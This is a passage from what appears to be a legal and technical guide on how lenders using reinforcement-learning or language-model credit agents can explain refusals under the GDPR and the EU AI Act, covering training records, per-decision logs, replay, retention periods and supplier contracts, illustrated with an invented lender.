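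The criteria and the reasons need separate rows because a model's overall weights may not show what decided a single case. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) gives the example of a model that generally gives income half the weight, although credit history was decisive for one applicant. Górski also reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court had required only the overall weights. The Amsterdam ruling dates from 2023, and that position is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's later statement that the person is entitled to an explanation of the result.

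### Does the training objective count as a principle?

The lender's developers trained its agent to maximise long-run profit. It is open to interpretation whether that objective is one of the "principles actually applied", because CK's case concerned a scoring formula and nobody asked the Court about training.

Several passages support including the agent's objective in the explanation. The CJEU read "logic involved" broadly, as "all relevant information" about the procedure and principles. It also cited the EU regulators' guidelines, which say a controller should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. The objective can be essential to understanding a refusal. An agent that maximises profit may refuse an applicant who is very likely to repay. If she doesn't know the objective, she may assume that the lender expects her to default, and contest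 a prediction that nobody made. The objective also fits into one sentence, so the Court's objection to complex formulas does not apply.

The wording of the standard supports the opposite reading, that an explanation need not state the objective. The explanation concerns the principles applied in using *her* data to reach a result, and the developers applied the reward function during training, to simulated customers or other people's records. Advanzia's two agents set different limits, which shows that the reward function doesn't determine the outcome. Richard de la Tour lists method, criteria and weighting, but not what the designer wanted the system to achieve. A statement of how different data would have changed the result doesn't include the objective either, so if such a statement can be sufficient, the objective isn't required.

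The better answer probably depends on how the agent decides. An agent like Advanzia's picks the action with the highest estimated reward, and the lender's agent does much the same when it compares the value of approving with zero. Both use an estimate of profit to decide about the individual applicant, so it is natural to call "choose whatever is expected to earn the most" a principle actually applied. Preference data shaped the language-model agent during training, but the agent doesn't compare its options against the training objective when it reads a loan file. The lender's prompt accompanies every application, so it is much more plausibly a principle that the lender applied, although that doesn't prove the model followed it.

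Even where the law does not require it, a lender can usefully disclose the system's training objective, provided the lender presents it as a fact about training. The lender can support the statement "We trained the system to maximise our long-run profit" from its own files. It would need other evidence to say "The system refused you in order to maximise our profit", because that is a claim about the goal the system learned.

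### Explanation or justification

Some lawyers doubt that technical explanations can meet the legal standard. Górski argues that the usual methods help developers find bugs but produce results that lawyers and consumers can't do much with. In earlier studies he cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages in which software had marked the fragments most relevant to its classification. Tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. The methods also only approximate the original model and don't always match it. Górski concludes that a company can comply formally and still leave the consumer with nothing to act on, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

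Górski's alternative is justification, which he explains by comparison with a court. People expect a judge to set out the facts and the relevant law and connect them in an argument that others can examine. Nobody expects her to describe her neurons firing or her mind wandering during the hearing. She also may not simply say that an expert reached the conclusion, even if she nearly always follows experts. Górski wants a bank that relies on a scoring system to do the same, by setting out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions, and reasoning from them to the decision.

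Górski discusses the SCHUFA case but not *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which supports part of his argument and complicates the rest. The Court agrees that formulas are not enough and that the person must be able to contest the decision. But it also requires the controller to explain what it "actually applied", and a justification written afterwards can be clear and lawful yet unrelated to how the system reached its result. CK had already received an account that did not match the assessment behind the refusal. The risk grows if a language model writes the justification, which Górski considers possible in principle. He acknowledges that such models can present false information as fact and proposes supporting them with a layer of logical rules.

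Górski's case against technical methods is also too broad. His own survey of them includes statements of what the applicant could change to reverse the decision, such as cancelling credit cards, which an applicant can understand without training.

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, think that technical methods can produce something close to legal reasoning. They favour computational argumentation, in which software represents a decision as arguments that support and defeat one another. A precedent, for example, becomes one rule for the claimant, one for the defendant, and a third that determines which prevails. This helps a person contest a decision, because she can see which argument to attack. Such an explanation is most convincing when the system actually decides by weighing these arguments. A neural-network credit agent doesn't, so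 an argument reconstructed from its behaviour would still have to match what the lender actually applied. The paper lists empirical validation in judicial settings as an open problem.

The lender needs both kinds of account and should keep them separate. The explanation describes what the agent did with the applicant's data and has to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the system computed. The justification gives the lender's reasons for considering that way of deciding acceptable, and, as Müller argued, it has to come from people. Regulators already ask for some of this justification in the guidelines Górski quotes, which call for controllers to say why the categories of data they use are pertinent.

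In the invented case, the agent adds 2 euros for every month the applicant has lived at her address. A faithful explanation will include this. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires a creditworthiness assessment to be based on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. She could argue that time at an address is not such a circumstance, and the lender would have to defend its use of the data. If it has no good defence, it needs to change the agent, because a clearer explanation would expose the fault without correcting it.

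## What to record before and during training

A lender can only support the statement "We trained the system to maximise our long-run profit" if it still has the files from training. It can't work out the reward function from the trained policy, because different reward functions can produce the same policy. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the agent's best action the same in every case. The people who wrote the formula may also have left by the time somebody asks, since a dispute like CK's can last for years.

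### Which records the law requires

The GDPR's duties already apply. Article 5(2), the accountability principle, makes the controller responsible for showing that it complies. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing starts, and its examples of such processing include automated evaluations that lead to significant decisions about people. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing and its purpose, explains why it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. Neither article mentions reward functions. Training on customers' records is also processing, so the lender should finish the assessment before the first run.

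Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before putting the system into service, and to keep the documentation up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the main design choices, with the reasoning and assumptions behind them. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create.

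These requirements start on 2 December 2027 for credit agents, and many existing agents will be exempt for longer. Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act shows that the final amendments adopted the Commission's cut-off for older systems in Article 111(2), which is the date Chapter III begins to apply. If a lender puts an agent into service before then, the Act's high-risk rules, including Article 86, will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, an Annex IV file is good practice and worth starting now, because a lender that redesigns its agent in 2028 will have to document the reasoning behind choices it made in 2026.

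A lender that builds its agent on a language model will probably owe this documentation too. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and uses it to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even though it didn't change the underlying model. The same reasoning applies to a lender that prompts a chat system to underwrite loans. The original vendor must then help with documentation, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

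Annex XI also requires the developer of the language model to state what the model "is designed to optimise for", but the developer has to give that document only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and only on request. Annex XII, which lists what companies building on the model receive, doesn't include the statement, so a lender that wants it should require it in the contract. Developers of openly released models are exempt from both annexes unless the model poses systemic risk, but the lender can at least keep its own copy of such a model.

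The table lists the records in the order developers should make them. "Good practice" means that the AI Act does not expressly require the item.

| When | Record | Question it answers later | If lost | AI Act basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reward function as code | What exactly did training score? | The policy does not reveal it | Good practice |
| Before training | Reward function in words, with reasons | What did the developers want? | Only memory remains | Annex IV, 2(b) |
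| Before training | Rejected alternatives | Could the lender have chosen differently? | Only memory remains | Partly Annex IV, 2(b) |
| Before training | Constraints | Did a person rule out this result? | Code or tests may show some | Annex IV, 2(b) |
| Before training | Training data or simulator | What experience did the agent learn from? | Rarely recoverable | Annex IV, 2(d), for a description |
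| Before training | Preference data and principles | Which answers did training favour? | Not recoverable | Annex XI, 2(b) and 2(c), for a description |
| Each run | Seeds, settings and software versions | Did chance affect the result? | Not recoverable | Good practice |
| Each run | Checkpoints | What would this version decide? | Retraining gives a similar policy at best | Good practice |
| Release | Evaluations | Did the lender know of a fault? | Tests are repeatable, their dates are not | Annex IV, 2(g) |
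| Release | Known gaps between reward and intent | Did the lender foresee the problem? | Only memory remains | Partly Annex IV, 3 and 4 |
| Update | Dated list of changes | Which version decided, and how did it differ? | Checkpoints may show some | Annex IV, 1(a) and 6 |
| Retirement | Working copy of the policy | Can anyone still test the explanation? | Not recoverable | Good practice |

### Before training

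Developers should record the reward function both as code and in words, because each omits information that the other can supply. The phrase "long-run profit", for example, doesn't specify a time horizon, which the discount factor γ sets in the code. If the agent acts once a month, money that arrives *t* months from now counts γ^t times as much as money today. A loss in three years keeps about 70% of its weight if γ is 0.99 but about 2% if γ is 0.9, so at the lower value, defaults in the third year hardly affect what the agent learns. The code contains the value of γ but not the developers' reasons for choosing it. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, treat the time horizon as a separate design choice, alongside the reward and the information the agent receives.

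A record of rejected alternatives shows what the lender knew it was giving up. If its developers considered a penalty for refusing people who would have repaid, but dropped it because it reduced profit, the lender knew that its agent would turn away some reliable borrowers and accepted this. Some companies will prefer not to write that down. Annex IV requires the rationale for key design choices, which is hard to give without mentioning the alternatives, but it doesn't require a list of them.

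The record should include the constraints on an agent's actions, because they can explain results that have nothing to do with learning. Advanzia's agents could multiply a credit limit by at most 1.40. If a customer asks why her limit rose by 40% and not 50%, Advanzia can explain that a person set that maximum.

The records on training data should cover where the data came from, why they were originally collected, and what is missing. Article 10 of the AI Act lists all three among the matters a provider must manage. For a lender, the most important gap is usually the lack of outcomes for people it refused in the past. If the agent trained in a simulator, the developers should keep the simulator too. A reviewer of the Rappi agent, for example, would need the customer models to check whether an error in them had shaped the agent's policy.

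Keeping the data themselves is harder to justify. Annex IV requires a description of the data sets, and the GDPR limits how long a controller may store personal data. The lender can often keep the simulator, summary statistics and the code that prepared the data, and delete the customer records when it no longer needs them. If it wants to keep them longer, it should give its reasons in the impact assessment.

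For a language model, the developer should keep the pairs of answers that the judges compared, the judges' choices and instructions, and the wording of any principles at the time. A reward can have many parts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, uses written criteria as the reward, each with a title, a description and a weight. A language model writes the criteria from a question and a reference answer, following a prompt to sort them into essential, important and optional points and common pitfalls. A reviewer would need the criteria and weights to reconstruct what training rewarded. To trace where the criteria came from, the reviewer would also need the reference answers, the prompt and the version of the model that wrote the criteria.

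### At each run

Training depends partly on chance. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines which actions the agent tries early on. Two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce policies that make different decisions about some applicants. A refused applicant could reasonably ask whether another run would have approved her, and the lender can answer only if it kept the policies from its other runs.

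The seed alone may not be enough to recreate a lost policy. Parallel processors can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences can grow over thousands of training steps. Developers should therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the policy's numbers at particular moments. A network the size of Advanzia's, with 19,000 numbers at four bytes each, takes up about 76 kilobytes, so its developers could keep every checkpoint they were likely to want. A large language model takes up far more space, and if it runs on the vendor's computers, the lender has no copy. The lender should then use a fixed, dated version and agree with the vendor how long that version will remain available.

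Developers should also record the training runs they abandoned. If they trained twenty policies and released the most profitable one, they made a choice that isn't recorded in the reward function. A lender that uses prompts to direct an existing language model should likewise keep every prompt it tested, the results, and its reason for choosing the final one.

### At release

Annex IV requires test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. The tests must cover accuracy and possible discrimination. If the lender loses a report, it can repeat the test as long as it still has the checkpoint and the test data, but it can't recreate the evidence that it knew the result before release.

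The release file should also record where the reward differs from what the lender wants. Annex IV comes close to requiring this, because the provider has to describe foreseeable unintended outcomes and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, but neither item expressly covers the reward function.

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) developed the white paper's idea into a voluntary template with six sections: system details, the intent of the optimisation, the system's relationship to people and institutions, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. They thought model cards, which briefly describe a trained model's uses and performance, were not enough for systems whose effects change over time. Model cards also don't record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove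 those expectations wrong.

Several of the template's questions would help a lender explain a decision years later. Designers have to say how they scaled the terms of the reward, and which measures they monitor but do not include in the reward. They list known cases of reward hacking, where an agent collects reward in a way nobody intended, and say how their system avoids this. They assess how far tests in a simulator support conclusions about real use. The report ends with a changelog, which Gilbert and colleagues consider its main difference from other forms of documentation.

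The paper applies the template to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022, with help from the chatbot's designers. The exercise raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, what outputs would make the designers take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. The paper gives example reports but does not test whether writing them changes what developers do.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose a newer scheme, the "decision–action lineage", which is an auditable chain from source data through inference and decision to the effects. It is useful for tracing a decision, but the reward function is not one of its stages.

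A short entry for the invented lender's agent might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Version 3, in service from 14 September 2026, replaces version 2 |
| Reward in words | Interest and fees received, minus money lost through default, over 36 months; zero for a refusal |
| Reward in code | Stored file and version number; γ = 0.99 per month |
| Rejected alternative | Penalty for refusing applicants who would have repaid; cut simulated profit by 6% |
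| Constraints | No access to nationality or age; no limit above 5,000 euros |
| Training | Simulator based on loans approved from 2019 to 2025; no outcomes for refused applicants |
| Expected behaviour | Income and missed payments decide most cases; time at address matters little |
| Runs | Five seeds; released run 4, the most profitable; runs disagreed on 3% of test applicants |
| Known gap | The lender wants to serve anyone who can afford the credit, but the reward counts only profit |
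| Review needed if | Approval rates for people new to their address fall by 5 points, or the lender changes the simulator |

In the refused applicant's case, the entry would support the statement about profit and identify the version of the agent that made the decision. It would also show that the lender knew the agent's reward could lead it to refuse people who could afford the credit.

### At each update

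Annex IV requires the provider to describe relevant changes over the system's life and how each version relates to earlier ones. The system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial only if it was not foreseen in the first assessment and either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A lender assesses its credit agent itself, because Article 43 does not involve an outside body for this use.

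Schnurr describes several borderline cases with a recruitment system that carry over easily to credit. An employer might regularly retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance across demographic groups. The employer might also change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off through the vendor's settings page. The vendor might replace the underlying language model. Whether each change is substantial depends heavily on what the provider anticipated in the first assessment, so providers can choose how broadly to write it.

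This gives a lender an incentive to foresee everything. Writing only "we may retrain the agent as needed" in the assessment shouldn't protect the lender, because that plan sets no limits anyone could check. Schnurr draws a more useful test from the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guidance on product rules. Roughly, a change is substantial if the original risk assessment didn't cover it, the product becomes more dangerous or dangerous in a new way, and it therefore needs extra safeguards. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on how to apply the concept to AI.

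An agent can also start behaving differently when nobody has changed it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses a system that scores patients' risk before surgery, and other systems rely on the score. The vendor recalibrates the scoring system under an approved plan, and a later, unchanged system performs worse because the scores now mean something different. Advanzia's agents similarly rely on a separate model for their default probabilities. If the bank's risk staff recalibrated that model, an unchanged agent could give the same customer a different limit. The changelog should therefore record changes to every model that feeds the agent, and any edits to a prompt.

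The lender should log changes even when they are clearly not substantial. A one-word edit to a prompt may have no legal consequences, but if it was made the day before the applicant was refused, the lender needs to know which wording the agent received.

### Agents that keep learning

Some agents keep learning after release, so a version number identifies a policy only if the lender saves a copy whenever the policy changes. If a network the size of Advanzia's learned every night, a year of nightly copies would take about 28 megabytes. If it learned after every customer, the lender would have to store each update in order, or collect the updates and apply them once a day. Daily updates make explanations much easier because everyone who applies on the same day faces the same policy.

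Under Article 43(4), changes to these systems do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The description has to be detailed, so "the agent will continue to learn" is unlikely to be enough. The lender could specify which data the agent may learn from, how far approval rates may move, and which test results would lead staff to stop the learning and restore an earlier checkpoint. Schnurr notes that changes beyond the limits in the risk assessment could create new risks and fall outside the exception.

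Under Article 15(4), the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence the agent's later inputs. This can easily happen in lending. If the agent refuses most applicants who have recently moved, it will collect few repayment records from them and have little chance to correct its estimate of their credit risk. If the agent makes some decisions only to explore, the lender should record how often it does so and on what terms.

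### At retirement

Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes into service. If an agent makes decisions for twelve years, that period ends while the agent is still in use. For explanations, it makes more sense to count from the agent's last decision and to keep the records for as long as someone could still bring a claim. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the documentation as part of their financial-services records. The article does not specify whether their retention period differs, so ten years is the safer minimum for them.

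The lender should archive the final policy and the software that runs it, and check that the archived copy works before shutting down the old system. It should also record the dates each version was in use, so staff can match a decision to the version that produced it. The details of individual decisions belong in the decision log.

### Records of intentions

One objection to these records is that they describe what the developers intended, while the applicant wants to know what the agent did. A description of the reward function wouldn't reveal whether the agent had learned a different goal. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, and the documents the Act requires do little to change that. Under Annex VI, the provider of a credit agent, in this case the lender, checks for itself that its development process matches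 the documentation. That check doesn't cover why the agent refused someone.

The objection is strong against a lender that does only what the AI Act requires. Neither Annex IV nor Article 18 requires the provider to keep the trained policy, so a lender could keep every required document for ten years and still be unable to run the agent that refused the applicant. The GDPR gives a better reason to keep the policy, because the controller must explain the procedure it "actually applied" and be able to show that it complied.

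Keeping checkpoints and evaluations largely answers the objection, because they preserve evidence of behaviour. Statements of intent are more useful when the lender can compare them with that evidence. In the invented entry, the developers expected time at an address to matter little, but in the released agent, 20 months at the same address cancel out a missed payment. The dated entry shows that nobody planned this, so the lender can't later present it as a deliberate lending policy. The comparison is only reliable if the entry is genuine, so the lender would need separate proof that nobody had rewritten it after the refusal.

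## What to record when each decision is made

To explain why it refused the applicant on 3 December 2026, the lender needs a decision log, written at the time, that identifies the inputs, the policy version and the result. Training records can show that the lender rewarded its agent for profit, but they contain nothing about that applicant. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest testing such logs by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them alone. They surveyed research on language-model agents that trade on financial markets and found no study that recorded everything a reviewer would need. Researchers most often kept the agent's own statement of its reasons, and least often checked whether it would decide the same way again on the same inputs.

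Companies' logs have similar gaps. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, notes that businesses often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds. In a test described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), existing logs of language-model agents rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

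### The fields

The table shows a complete entry for the refused applicant, with invented details. Some fields are needed for replay, which means running the stored policy again on the stored inputs to see whether it gives the recorded decision. Others let a reviewer check the outcome, and the rest only help a reader understand what happened.

| Field | Entry for the refused applicant | Use |
|---|---|---|
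| Decision number and time | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 | Reader |
| Inputs as the agent received them | Income 2,100; missed payments 1; months at address 10 | Replay |
| Source and time of each input | Payslip of 30 November; credit agency at 10:41; application form | Reader |
| Policy version and software | Version 3, run 4 | Replay |
| Memory or earlier state | None | Replay |
| Prompt, settings and tool calls | None (not a language model) | Replay |
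| Options considered, with scores | Approve −20; refuse 0 | Check |
| Random draw | None | Replay |
| Threshold and any later rules | Approve if above 0 | Replay |
| Result | Refused | Check |
| What a human did, and for how long | Nothing | Reader |

The lender should log inputs in the form the agent received them, because other software may have changed them on the way. Suppose the credit agency's computer failed to respond, and the lender's software entered one missed payment in place of the missing data. With no missed payments, the agent would have valued the application at +20 and approved it, so the substituted value would be the reason for the refusal. The application file alone would not show this. The lender should also record the source of each input so that an applicant who thinks the data are wrong can find out whom to ask for a correction, even though replay doesn't require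 it.

The lender should store the scores even though a successful replay would reproduce them. Stored scores remain available if replay later becomes impossible, and they make the check more sensitive. If a replay gives −19 instead of the stored −20, the agent still refuses, but the difference shows that something has changed. For an agent like Advanzia's, the scores would take up only 40 bytes per decision.

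Language-model agents need longer entries. The lender has to keep the whole prompt, including any documents the software added to it, and the exact wording and result of each tool call (a request the agent sends to another program, such as a credit-file lookup). Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of such agents on invented compliance and data-repair tasks. One agent processed a record with a negative trade price three times and chose to quarantine it each time, but it called a tool that escalates the case to a human only in the first run. The logs recorded the names of tools but did not consistently keep the requests and results, so nobody could tell from them why the runs differed.

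The log should also contain the model's raw answer. When Khatchadourian's software could not find a permitted decision in the answer, it filled in the last option on the list, and the basic records did not distinguish these defaults from real choices. A lender with similar software might refuse an applicant because the software couldn't interpret the model's answer, "approve, subject to proof of income". The log should include any reasoning the model writes, since that is part of its output, though the reasoning may not be truthful.

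If a loan officer takes part, the log should show what she saw, which documents she opened, what she changed, and when she started and finished. The lender may need this to show that her involvement was meaningful. Spending only forty seconds on a long file is strong evidence that it wasn't. Half an hour is weaker evidence that it was, because she may have left the file open while doing something else. These entries are also personal data about the officer, so the lender should tell her what it records.

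Software outside the agent should write the log to storage that the agent can't alter. Ren and colleagues treat any record an agent can rewrite afterwards as the agent's account of itself, however detailed it is.

### A refusal decided by chance

Suppose the lender replaces its fixed cutoff with a policy that gives each applicant a probability of approval, perhaps to learn about people it would otherwise always refuse. This applicant's probability is 0.3. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, explains how a computer makes such a choice. The computer divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per option, each as long as that option's probability, and then draws a random number from that range. Here, a number below 0.3 means approval and any other means refusal. The computer draws 0.62, so it refuses her.

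If the log contains the random draw of 0.62, a reviewer can repeat the calculation and will get a refusal every time. The lender can tell the applicant that her data gave her a 30% chance of approval and that a random draw decided the outcome.

If the lender stored only the 0.3, it can explain why her chance of approval was 30% rather than 80%, but not why it refused her, because the same policy approves three in ten people with exactly her data. Citing her missed payment wouldn't explain the refusal, since the approved applicants with the same data had also missed one. Running the policy again with a new draw doesn't help, because the result would show only the outcome of that draw.

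Storing the random seed is worse than storing the draw, because the lender also has to know how many random numbers it had used before it reached the applicant. If 412 applicants came before her that day and each used one draw, her result depends on the 413th number. If one of their records is missing, the lender would miscount and use the wrong number.

A language model usually chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, by a random draw. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. If "approve" and "refuse" were the only possible tokens, and "approve" had a probability of 30% at temperature 1, it would have about 16% at temperature 0.5 and 40% at temperature 2. At temperature zero the model would always refuse. In Khatchadourian's experiments, the basic logs wrongly recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models. The software had not sent any temperature, so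 the models ran at the provider's default. A lender relying on such a log could mistakenly tell an applicant that chance played no part in her refusal.

Many lenders would do better to avoid the problem by having the model produce a score and applying a written cutoff to it, which confines any remaining variation to the score.

### Why replay fails

A replay can give a different answer even when the draw was recorded. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a paper on finding faults in teams of language-model agents, sets out conditions for a faithful replay. The code, settings and starting point must stay the same, and the surrounding software must respond in the same way to the same events. The log must contain every model response, tool result and outside input that affected the agent's state. Before reusing a recorded answer, the replay program must also check that the agent's request matches the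 original one.

A log of one customer's data would not be enough to replay the Rappi agent's decision about her, because that decision also depended on the agent's earlier decisions about other customers. Memory causes a similar problem in language-model agents. Ren and colleagues describe a hypothetical trading agent that reads a falsified headline on day 1, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys the company's shares on days 3 and 5. A reviewer who has only the inputs from day 5 would not find the headline. None of the designs in their survey records which beliefs each later decision relied on.

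**Changed outside data.** If a replay fetches a new report from the credit agency, that report may have been corrected since the decision. The computer's clock can cause the same problem less visibly. If the lender's software calculates the months at an address from today's date, a replay in November 2027 will give the applicant 21 months instead of 10. The agent will value her application at +2 and approve it, although nobody has changed the policy. *Proof of Execution* (2026), which proposes a way to verify agents' actions, says that replay cannot cover any changeable source that the log did not capture. It also points out that a successful replay shows only consistency with the record. If the credit agency invented the missed payment, the replay will still give −20.

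**Non-deterministic computation.** A hosted language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, because of the same kind of rounding differences that make training hard to repeat. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to servers that process several customers' requests in a batch. The size of each batch depends on how busy the server is (Willison, 2025). If two answers are almost equally likely, other customers' requests could therefore change the decision. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) considers exact repetition a solvable engineering problem, though it makes responses somewhat slower. One of the methods it describes enforces repeatable results only for requests that need them, which would suit a supplier whose customers include lenders.

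If the supplier switches off the model version that refused the applicant, the lender has only the responses it stored. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) presents a system that records all model and tool responses and plays them back to rebuild a past run exactly. The lender can use the playback to check what its own software did with the model's answer, but not to find out whether the model would have approved her without the missed payment, because the playback doesn't run the model.

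How often replay fails depends on whether the reviewer compares only the decisions or also the steps that led to them. On Khatchadourian's data-repair task, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the same decision in all three runs on 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. Another model sometimes used the same tools in the same order and reached different decisions. Even if a replay ends in the same refusal, a difference in the steps matters for the explanation if the agent consulted different information about the applicant.

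### The legal minimum and the length of a dispute

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks, monitoring the system after release, and helping deployers oversee its operation. It doesn't list explaining a decision to the person concerned. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so it doesn't specify which fields a lender must keep about a credit decision.

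Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Other law can set a different period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the records that financial-services law already requires. All three articles are in the postponed part of the Act, so they don't bind the lender yet.

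Six months is far too short a time to keep logs needed for explanations. Under that minimum, the lender could delete the entry for 3 December 2026 in early June 2027. If the applicant asked for an explanation in May and the lender needed the full three months for a complex request, the entry could be gone before the answer was due. Court cases take much longer, as CK's did. In the Austrian mail-order case, the credit check was seven years old by the time the Supreme Administrative Court ruled.

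American rules come closer to keeping records for as long as they might be needed in a dispute. Regulation B generally requires creditors to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, but an applicant has up to five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A sensible retention period is the time limit for legal claims where the applicant lives, plus a few months in case papers arrive late. Once an applicant complains, the lender should suspend deletion until the case ends.

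### The logging standards

Technical standards are meant to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, was still unfinished in mid-2026. National bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached the final draft stage by 5 June. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, links the international text to the AI Act. Its public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment, opened on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

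The catalogue entry iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* listed 14 June 2027 as the planned publication date for the European version of the international standard, though this may change. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the European standards bodies have agreed to skip the final vote on delayed AI standards if the enquiry goes well. The Commission then reviews each standard before companies that follow it can be legally presumed to comply with the Act. Work on quality management is further ahead, and CEN and CENELEC adopted a standard for it in July 2026.

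A lender that follows the logging standard may still be unable to explain a refusal. DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of the draft, lists events that should trigger a log entry, including software errors, unusual inputs, users' requests and their results, and human oversight. VDE's summary of the information to log mostly covers errors and how the system handled them, along with times and component identifiers. The applicant's refusal involved no error, and the summary doesn't mention scores, thresholds or random draws, so the lender has to add those fields itself.

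### Full logs and data minimisation

The GDPR requires a controller to explain the procedure it actually applied, which it can't do from data it has deleted. The GDPR also requires controllers to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A log of every input, prompt and document for every applicant seems to break both rules, so some lenders will be tempted to delete it early. However, the right to erasure has an exception for data needed for legal claims. Article 18 also lets a person insist that a controller keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for her own legal claim.

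The conflict is easiest to reduce before the decision, by giving the agent less to read. The lender's agent uses three facts about an applicant, so the log needs only those three. If a language model reads a year of bank statements, the log has to include them, along with any payments they show to a clinic or a church. Replacing the statements with a cryptographic fingerprint protects privacy but removes the information needed to explain the decision. As Khatchadourian notes, a fingerprint can reveal that data have changed but can't explain a changed value without the data themselves.

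After the decision, the lender can limit who sees the log and what they may use it for, for example by letting complaints staff open individual entries but not marketing staff. Approved applicants seldom ask for explanations, so the lender could remove their names sooner and keep the rest of each entry for discrimination tests. It should set a deletion date when it creates each entry, so that it doesn't keep everything by default.

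### When the supplier holds the evidence

Piernot observes that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence. The AI Act only partly solves this. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text limits the deployer's duty to keep logs to those "under their control", which may exclude logs held on a supplier's servers. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on information and technical access, but only between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers. A lender that builds a credit agent on somebody else's model is a provider and can rely on this once the article applies. If it buys a finished agent instead, it is only a deployer and has to negotiate equivalent terms itself.

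If the supplier processes personal data on the lender's behalf, Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to make the supplier help with requests from the people concerned. The contract must also require the supplier to delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the lender chooses. A lender that chooses deletion without first taking a copy may destroy its own evidence.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and suppliers. In the meantime, a lender could ask for these:

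- Every response comes with the exact model version and the settings the supplier really applied.
- The supplier hands over all tool results and retrieved documents, and any random draws that affected the decision.
- The supplier gives six months' notice before it changes or withdraws a version, and lets the lender run tests on the old one until then.
- Records for a named decision arrive within ten days, because the lender usually has a month to answer the applicant.
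- A regulator or court can see the records directly if the supplier considers them secret.

A large supplier may refuse to give a small lender most of this. The lender can still store everything that passes between its own systems and the supplier's without anyone's permission, or run an openly released model itself. If it can do neither, it should think hard about whether to let the supplier's model decide alone.

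### Testing the log

A lender can test its log before anybody complains by picking twenty past decisions at random and giving the records to an employee who didn't build the agent. She has to identify the inputs and their sources, the policy version, the scores, the rule that produced the result, and what any human did, then replay each decision and explain every mismatch. Ren and colleagues propose similar sampling for audits, and judge success by whether the auditor can reproduce the decision, or explain why the replay differs, without relying on the agent's own explanation. Two working days per decision would be a reasonable limit, given how little time the lender has to answer a real request.

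A sample of twenty decisions has an 88% chance of including at least one defective entry if one entry in ten is defective, but only a 33% chance if one in fifty is. Because the sample can easily miss rare faults, the lender should add some cases on purpose, such as the oldest decision still on file, one from each policy version, and a few where a loan officer overruled the agent.

When a lender can't obtain a hosted model's random draws, the number of replays also affects how often they all agree. Khatchadourian gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A lender that tests with three replays one year and eight the next could conclude that its agent had become less reliable when nothing about the agent had changed.

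If the employee can't reconstruct a decision, the lender should add the missing field to all future entries. The old entry will still be incomplete, so if the applicant later asks for the reasons, the lender should admit that it can't establish them and have a loan officer make a new decision on her application.

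## Explaining a decision from its inputs

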